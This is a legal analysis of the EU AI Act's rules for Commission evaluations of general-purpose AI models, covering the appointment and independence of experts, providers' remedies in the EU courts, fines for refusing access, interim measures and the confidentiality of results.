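Article 3(3) also applies Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires professional secrecy even after the work has ended. An expert who later joins a competitor therefore may not disclose the provider's secrets to it, although a breach would be hard to detect.

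CCIA wanted strict duties to delete data when an expert's contract ends. The final text largely meets this request. Experts are held to the same limits on data as the Commission under Article 78(2) of the Act, which include deleting data once they no longer need it. They may therefore have to delete some data earlier than CCIA asked. For example, an expert who needs a copy of the model's weights only for a two-week test must delete it after the test, even if the contract runs for another six months.

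CCIA had less success on security checks. It criticised the draft for requiring the Commission only to "take into account" whether an expert has security protocols, and wanted the protocols to be mandatory and verified. The Commission must now "take into account and assess" whether an expert has them, but the Regulation sets no minimum standard. An expert may also have "access to" protocols rather than their own. This is sensible for a professor who works in a secure room at the Commission or on locked-down machines at the provider's premises, but would be reckless for one who wanted to keep the model's weights on a university server.

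### What a provider can do about an expert

CCIA pointed out that the draft gave providers no formal way to object to an expert. It argued that a provider may know things the Commission doesn't, such as an expert's links to a competitor or an old lawsuit. Article 3(5) now lets providers submit "reasoned observations" if they think an appointed expert doesn't meet the criteria. They can challenge the expert's competence as well as their independence.

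The provider's opportunity to submit observations on the expert is less than a right to object, because the observations don't suspend the evaluation and the Regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to consider them. Articles 3 and 4 also don't require the Commission to tell the provider who the expert is, and a provider can't comment on an expert it can't identify. The Commission should therefore name the expert before the tests begin, which would also let it replace an unsuitable expert without repeating any work.

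Giving providers a veto over experts would have been worse. Many good testers have worked for a provider, so a company could usually find a reason to reject one expert after another.

The Commission may end an appointment on three grounds under Article 3(6):

- a material change in circumstances puts the expert's independence in serious doubt;
- the expert fails to protect confidential information adequately;
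- the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

The last ground contains a drafting error. It refers to observations under paragraph 4, but paragraph 4 deals with data security and paragraph 5 covers the provider's observations. The Commission probably inserted a paragraph at a late stage and forgot to update the reference. A court would almost certainly read the reference as meaning paragraph 5, because otherwise the ground could never apply.

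The high standard of proof causes more difficulty, because whether the same evidence is enough can depend on when the conflict arose. Suppose a provider shows that an expert probably, but not certainly, still advises a competitor. That would not meet the third ground, but if the advisory work began after the appointment, the Commission could use the first ground, which requires only serious doubt.

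The grounds also don't cover an expert who is found, halfway through an evaluation, to have been hiding a consulting contract with the provider. The first ground doesn't fit because nothing has changed since the appointment, and the provider has no reason to complain about an expert it pays. Uuk had proposed requiring the Commission to revoke an appointment if the expert failed to disclose a serious conflict, but the final text doesn't include this. The Commission would have to argue that it can't keep an expert who fails the criteria, because Article 92(2) requires experts to meet them. It would be simpler to cover undisclosed conflicts in the expert's contract.

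The Regulation has no rule on what happens to tests that a dismissed expert has already run. If complete transcripts exist, another expert can check them and repeat a sample of the tests. Otherwise the Commission should start again.

### Three routes to an appointment

The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest and choose experts from those who reply, using the criteria in the call. It may also use a call to build a standing list, from which it can later pick experts without another selection procedure. A list set up in advance suits urgent evaluations. According to PPC Land, the March draft had an "open and transparent" selection procedure as the standard route. The final text replaced this with the call.

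Direct appointment from the scientific panel is the fastest route when no list exists. The Commission has already checked the members against Article 68(2), and their fields include capability evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. But the Commission can appoint only individuals this way. If a member works at a testing institute, the Commission can't appoint the institute with her, because Article 4(2) covers only experts who are panel members. And if the institute has a contract with the provider, the Commission should treat the contract as a tie between the member and the provider as well, even though she sits on the panel in a personal capacity.

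The Commission can also buy evaluation services through public procurement under Article 167 of the EU's Financial Regulation. This suits a large evaluation that needs a team and its own infrastructure, but a competitive tender usually takes months. CCIA wanted to make open procurement compulsory for all experts. That would make the choice of experts easier to scrutinise but wouldn't make them more independent, since the best bid may well come from a firm that works for providers.

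### Scoring evaluators who work for providers

The AI Office has done more public work on the independence of external evaluators, whom providers engage to meet their own duties. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system the AI Office is developing to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The AI Office wants evaluators to know the field they test and to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants gave mostly positive feedback but asked for clarifications and suggested how to score financial and management independence.

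The scores will not apply directly to the Commission's own experts. In its call for participants, the European Commission stated that the workshop was not meant to cover the requirements for the scientific panel or for Article 92 experts. (The disclaimer cites Article 92(3), on access, but plainly means Article 92(2).)

The work may still indicate what the AI Office will look for. It would be odd for the Office to require experience with a certain kind of test from a provider's evaluator but not from its own, so the standards for qualifications could be much the same. Financial independence is different because a provider usually pays its external evaluator, so a scoring system has to tolerate some dependence and measure it. The Commission pays its own experts and can require them to be more independent of providers.

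The European Commission says the January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations may also cover cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. If the AI Office decides that people who work inside a provider for months need a cooling-off period before taking a job there, it will find it hard to explain why an expert with the same access under Article 92 does not.

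## Refusal, court review and what follows an evaluation

A provider that receives an access decision must give the Commission access to its model by the deadline, even if it considers the decision unlawful and has already challenged it in court. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it but can't enter its premises to reach the model. A judge could suspend the decision before the deadline, but the provider would find it hard to meet the conditions for suspension.

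No access decision had become public by early December 2026, so nobody knows how the courts would treat one. The best guide is EU competition law, which Orrick (2024) also used to draw lessons about the Commission's powers under the Act. The Commission has spent decades demanding documents from reluctant companies in competition cases, and the courts have dealt with many of the disputes that an access decision could raise.

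### A request that is also a decision

Article 92(3) allows the Commission to "request" access, while Article 2(1) of the Implementing Regulation refers to a "decision requesting access". The difference matters because, under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), companies can ask the EU courts to annul only acts with binding legal effects, which include decisions addressed to them but not simple requests.

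In *IBM v Commission* (60/81, 1981), however, the Court of Justice looked at an act's substance rather than its name, and asked whether it changed the company's legal position. A request under Article 92 would pass this test whatever it was called, because paragraph 5 obliges the provider to comply and paragraph 4 requires the request to mention fines. The Commission removed a doubt by calling the request a decision, but gained no power by doing so.

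In competition law, the Commission can send a "simple request", which a company may leave unanswered, or adopt a decision that requires an answer. The legislators copied this distinction for certain AI systems in the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but Articles 91 and 92 don't contain it. The AI Office still titled its first information requests, of 24 August, "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office may have borrowed the two-step method from competition law, which would explain the press reports that companies would get a second request before they risked a fine.

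The Office could do the same with access. Suppose an official writes to ask for an API key "for the purposes of Article 92" within three weeks, without mentioning fines. The provider could probably decline safely, since paragraph 4 requires the request to mention them, but it couldn't challenge the letter in court. If the letter did mention fines, a court would most likely treat it as a decision.

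### Who must comply, and by when

Article 92(5) places the duty on the provider "or its representative". Article 54 requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market. This representative may be a law firm, which can receive the decision but can't give access to the provider's servers. The people who represent the company by law or under its statutes, usually its directors, must therefore provide the access. They don't risk a personal fine under Article 101, which covers only providers.

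The Commission sets the deadline for access, and the rules contain no minimum period. Under Article 12(2) of the Implementing Regulation, time starts to run on the next working day. If a decision with a ten-day limit arrives on Friday 8 January 2027, the count starts on Monday and access is due on Wednesday 20 January, two days later than if the count had started on Saturday.

When a provider asks for an extension, the Commission must assess whether the provider has substantiated its reasons and whether a delay could harm the investigation. Needing time to build a secure test environment, as shown by an engineer's schedule, is a good reason, but wanting to wait for a court's judgment is a poor one because that could take years. A request doesn't suspend the deadline, so a provider that has had no reply by then should give whatever access it can, such as access through the API, and provide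 the secure environment later.

### The price of refusing

If a provider intentionally or negligently fails to give the Commission access to its model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101, as the Commission publishes it, sets this ceiling for every kind of failure, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports a lower one for refusals.

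This is stricter than competition law in one respect. Competition law caps fines at 1% of turnover for obstructing an investigation and 10% for a cartel, so a guilty company may do better by obstructing. Under the AI Act, a provider can't lower its maximum fine by hiding the model, although it might still prefer a fine for refusal to a finding that its model is dangerous.

Obstruction can be harder to classify than refusal. If a provider opens an API on time but supplies a twentieth of the throughput specified in the decision, it hasn't given the access the Commission ordered. If it secretly substitutes a safer model, the evaluators have no access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Both should count as failures to provide access under Article 101.

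It's less clear what the Commission could do if a provider deleted old checkpoints after hearing that an evaluation was likely, because no decision would yet require access to them. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents under the new Article 75a(6). Article 92 contains no such power, and by the time an access decision required the provider to keep the checkpoints, they might already be gone.

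### No right to enter, no daily penalty

The Commission has much stronger investigative powers under three other laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers large online platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers companies that control important digital services, and Regulation 1/2003 covers competition cases. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces the DSA's inspection rules, and Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the DMA's. Freshfields also lists interviews, interim measures and periodic penalty payments among the DSA powers.

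| Commission power or duty | AI models | AI systems under Article 75a | DSA, DMA and Regulation 1/2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter business premises in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy records and question staff there | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seal rooms or records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impose periodic penalty payments | Mentioned, but without rules | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
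| Publish final decisions | No duty | Duty | Duty |

The lack of an inspection power matters less than it appears from the table, because none of these laws lets Commission officials inspect an office in California. An inspection would be most useful against a European provider such as Mistral, or in the European offices of an American one. Without this power, the Commission mainly loses the ability to arrive unannounced and copy records before anyone deletes them, since an access decision gives the provider notice.

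Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026). The Commission could do this now if the companies agreed. Without their consent, it would need new legislation, and even that might not be enough for labs outside the EU.

If the AI Office inspects a company over its chatbot and finds a document about the underlying model by chance, it could probably use that document, because Article 75a(8) restricts the use of findings to "the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the rules on models. Using the inspection to look for such evidence deliberately would be risky. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (C-583/13 P, 2015), the Court annulled two inspection decisions because the Commission had briefed its inspectors, before an earlier visit, about a separate suspicion which that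 visit didn't cover.

A periodic penalty payment is a sum that a company owes for each day it fails to comply. Article 101 mentions these payments in a sentence on how to fix the amount, and the Implementing Regulation sets limitation periods for them. But neither text gives the grounds for imposing them, the procedure or a maximum amount. Uuk pointed out this gap in April 2026 and asked the Commission to close it in the Implementing Regulation.

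The Commission was right not to try, because an implementing regulation can hardly create a new penalty. The legislators could have created one in the Digital Omnibus, where they wrote full rules on periodic payments for AI systems, but they did not change Article 101. A court is very unlikely to accept a penalty without a stated ground or maximum, though the Commission might argue that the words in Article 101 must mean something.

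The two penalties differ mostly in timing. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. A periodic payment of 5% of average daily turnover would add about €1.4 million each day until the company gave access, reaching €300 million after 219 days. The Commission can impose a fine only after issuing preliminary findings and giving the company at least 21 days to reply, and the company can pay the fine and still refuse access.

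The Commission can still put some pressure on a provider that keeps refusing access. It must take the duration of an infringement into account when it sets a fine, so a longer refusal should lead to a larger fine. It could also adopt a second access decision after the first fine and impose another fine if the provider refused again.

### A provider with nothing in the EU

The Act applies to a lab in Singapore that sells API access to European customers, even if the lab has no staff, servers or bank account in the EU. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place models on the EU market from a third country (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The lab can also comply without much trouble, since evaluators can connect to a server in Singapore as easily as to one in Paris.

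Storing data abroad is a weak excuse for refusing access. In *Nuctech* (T-284/24 R, 2024), a case under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, the President of the General Court refused to suspend an inspection in which the Commission wanted employees' emails stored on servers in China. However, Nuctech had subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands that the Commission could inspect and fine.

The lab in Singapore has none. Under Article 299 TFEU, the Commission can enforce a fine through the courts of the Member States, but those courts can't seize assets in Singapore, and foreign courts often refuse to collect another government's penalties. The Commission might be able to seize money that European customers owe the lab. Otherwise it has to rely on the lab's interest in the European market. It can request withdrawal of the model under Article 93, and a European bank would probably hesitate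 to build on a model whose provider had ignored such a request. But Article 93 doesn't let the Commission order internet companies to block the service, so a determined lab could keep selling to less cautious customers.

### What a provider can do before the deadline

The earliest protection is the right to be heard. The European Union's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) gives providers, with the necessary adjustments, the rights in Article 18 of its *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a law on product supervision. An authority must state the exact grounds for any "measure, decision or order" and tell the company what legal remedies it has. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to comment beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent. In urgent cases, it must hear the company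 as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision.

The provider has a stronger case than the Commission on whether these rights apply to an access decision. The Commission itself calls the act a decision. And because Article 101 provides a separate hearing before a fine, Article 94 would cover little besides measures under Article 93 if it didn't cover access. The Commission might argue that competition law doesn't require a hearing before it orders a company to produce documents. It could avoid the dispute by sending the provider a draft and waiting 10 working days, which would also let the provider's engineers point out technical mistakes.

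After the decision, the provider has two months, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance, to ask the General Court to annul it. Its strongest argument may be that the Commission did not give adequate reasons. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Court of Justice annulled an order for information because the Commission's reasons were vague and generic even though its investigation had begun long before. An access decision that cited only "systemic risk" would have the same weakness.

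An annulment would come too late to prevent the tests. The General Court took nearly three years, from July 2020 to May 2023, to dismiss Meta's action against a competition-law order for documents (T-451/20). Winning would still help a provider, because the Commission couldn't use the results as evidence or keep a fine for refusing access.

A provider that refuses access and waits for the fine before arguing that the access decision was unlawful risks losing that argument. The decision becomes final once the time for challenging it has passed, and a court reviewing the fine would normally treat it as valid. The court could still cancel or reduce the fine on other grounds, and it could also increase the fine.

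Only a suspension can stop access in time. Under Article 278 TFEU, bringing an action doesn't automatically suspend a decision, but a judge can order suspension, within days if necessary. The provider must show that it has a serious legal argument and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The judge must also weigh the provider's interests against those of the Commission and the public.

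Whether the harm is irreparable depends on the kind of access. In *Commission v Akzo* (C-7/04 P(R), 2004), the President of the Court found no irreparable harm in officials merely reading disputed documents, since a later annulment would stop the Commission from using them. A provider would have trouble showing greater harm from questions sent through an API. It has a much better case if the Commission wants a copy of the weights, because a court could not undo the harm if that copy were stolen.

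The EU courts may refuse to suspend a Commission decision even if it would cause the company irreparable harm. In *Commission v Amazon* (C-639/23 P(R), 2024), the Vice-President of the Court accepted that Amazon would probably suffer such harm if it had to publish a register of advertisements under the DSA, but still refused a suspension because the public interest outweighed Amazon's. If the Commission suspected that a model could help hackers attack hospitals, it would have an even stronger public interest to cite.

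A provider is more likely to win better conditions for an evaluation than to stop it completely. In Meta's case, the President of the General Court suspended part of the order in October 2020 until the parties had set up a secure data room for documents that contained sensitive personal information and were unrelated to Meta's business. A provider could similarly ask the judge to suspend a transfer of weights until the Commission arranged to run the tests on the provider's machines.

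A plea that the Implementing Regulation is unlawful does not itself add delay. Under Article 277 TFEU, a provider can raise the plea as part of its action against an access decision, but not as a separate case. The deadline for challenging the Regulation directly passed in mid-October 2026, and most providers would have lacked standing anyway, because its rules on access affect them only through a later decision. If the plea succeeded, the court would set aside the disputed rule only in that case.

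The privilege against self-incrimination gives a provider even less basis for refusing access to its model. In *Orkem v Commission* (374/87, 1989), the Court held that a company must answer factual questions and produce documents, even damaging ones, but need not admit an infringement. A model resembles a document in that it exists before the Commission asks for it, so the provider can't refuse access on the ground that tests might reveal a breach. It could refuse to answer a question such as "Why did you neglect your duty to test the model?"

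If evaluators ask a model whether its developer trained it on pirated books and it answers yes, that answer is a test output, not an admission by the company. It is also poor evidence, because models often produce false statements about their own training.

### Measures and commitments

The provider can't challenge an evaluation's findings in court until the Commission acts on them with a measure or a fine. If the Commission proposes a fine, the provider can defend itself only in writing. BSA asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, as in competition cases, but the final text provides neither. The lack of an oral hearing matters when engineers disagree about how to interpret a test, because a few questions in person could settle a point that 50 pages of written argument leave open.

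Article 93 lists the measures, but they don't suit every finding. In the version the European Commission publishes, paragraph 1(a) lets it request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and representatives. It doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties to test models and mitigate systemic risk. If an evaluation shows that a provider tested a fairly harmless model carelessly, the Commission can't request better testing under point (a). It can't request mitigation under point (b) either, because that requires serious concern about a systemic risk. Withdrawal would be excessive, so the Commission can only fine the provider or raise the problem informally.

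If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request mitigation and, where necessary and appropriate, have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Cornelißen reports that in September 2026 the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could do this "in extreme cases". A refusal to give access might itself make withdrawal appropriate if the Commission already had good reason to think the model dangerous. For a large provider, losing the European market could cost far more than a fine.

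A provider of a model with systemic risk can often avoid such a request by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can end an investigation without a finding of infringement. The value of a commitment depends on its wording. The Commission can check a promise to monitor every internal agent from 1 March and report failures within two days, but "We will improve our monitoring" would be almost impossible to enforce.

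The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures prove ineffective or the systemic risk changes significantly. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called for reopening only where significant new evidence appears. That condition would be too narrow, because a model's risk can grow even if no one missed any evidence, for example when someone finds a new way around its safeguards.

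The results may also affect companies that build on the model. Under Article 75(3), a national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office for it. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. A finding about a model could therefore help a national authority decide whether a recruitment tool built on it complies with the Act.

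### Blocking a model before the case is decided

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

CCIA Europe argues that the Commission had no power to adopt this provision, because the Act and the product supervision law allow such measures only for AI systems. Uuk supports the provision because failures in one model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it.

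The industry's legal argument is stronger here than on model weights. Article 92(6) allows the Commission to regulate how it conducts evaluations, and Article 101(6) allows it to regulate proceedings for fines, but neither covers blocking a product. The DSA, the DMA and Regulation 1/2003 all expressly provide for interim measures, so the legislators knew how to grant this power.

The Commission's best argument for an implied power to order interim measures is *Camera Care v Commission* (792/79 R, 1980). The Court found such a power in an older competition regulation that didn't mention it, because the Commission's final decisions might otherwise come too late to matter. The Commission could argue that withdrawal under Article 93 might also come too late. But Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can request mitigation, and an implied power to skip this step would be hard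 to defend. If the Commission needs to stop a model quickly, requesting a restriction under Article 93(1)(c) would be safer because it requires no evaluation.

CCIA also complained that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. The final text still doesn't mention one, but Article 94 of the Act should grant it, with the usual exception for urgent cases.

The Commission also loses this power once it opens proceedings. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and an evaluation then reveals a serious danger, it can't rely on Article 5(3) in that case. Uuk called this limit arbitrary and asked the Commission to remove it, without success. It is hard to see a reason for the limit, since opening proceedings doesn't reduce the danger.

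### Who gets to see the results

Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation or a decision to fine a provider. Article 101(4) provides only for informing the Board about fines. For AI systems under Article 75a, the AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance, including the names of the companies and any penalties. The public might therefore learn more about a fine concerning an AI system, such as a chatbot, than about a fine concerning the model it uses.

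Uuk proposed that the Commission publish a summary after each evaluation. The summary would leave out trade secrets but be detailed enough to show what the Commission had examined and found. Without these summaries, he argued, journalists, civil society and the European Parliament could hardly judge how the Commission uses its powers. He also wanted outside researchers and affected companies to be able to submit evidence during proceedings. The Commission adopted neither proposal.

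Confidentiality matters for reasons beyond protecting trade secrets. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals choose which model to steal or which safeguard to attack. Publishing a preliminary result that later proved wrong could also do a provider lasting damage. In *Commission v Pilkington* (C-278/13 P(R), 2013), the Vice-President of the Court upheld a suspension that stopped the Commission from publishing information a company considered confidential, partly because publication is irreversible.

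These are reasons to edit and delay a summary, but not to keep the whole evaluation secret. The Commission could publish the model version, the question it examined, the kind of access it used and its general conclusion once the provider had fixed any dangerous weakness. The rules don't prevent it from doing this voluntarily, as long as it protects confidential information. A journalist's request for the documents under the EU's transparency law would probably fail while the investigation was open, since that law protects investigations and commercial interests.

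A useful summary would also have to explain the evaluators' choices. Martino Lena argues that AI safety depends on decisions about what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' decisions visible. The Commission's tests depend on the same kinds of decisions. A passing result means little unless readers know whether the evaluators stopped after ten attempts or a thousand.
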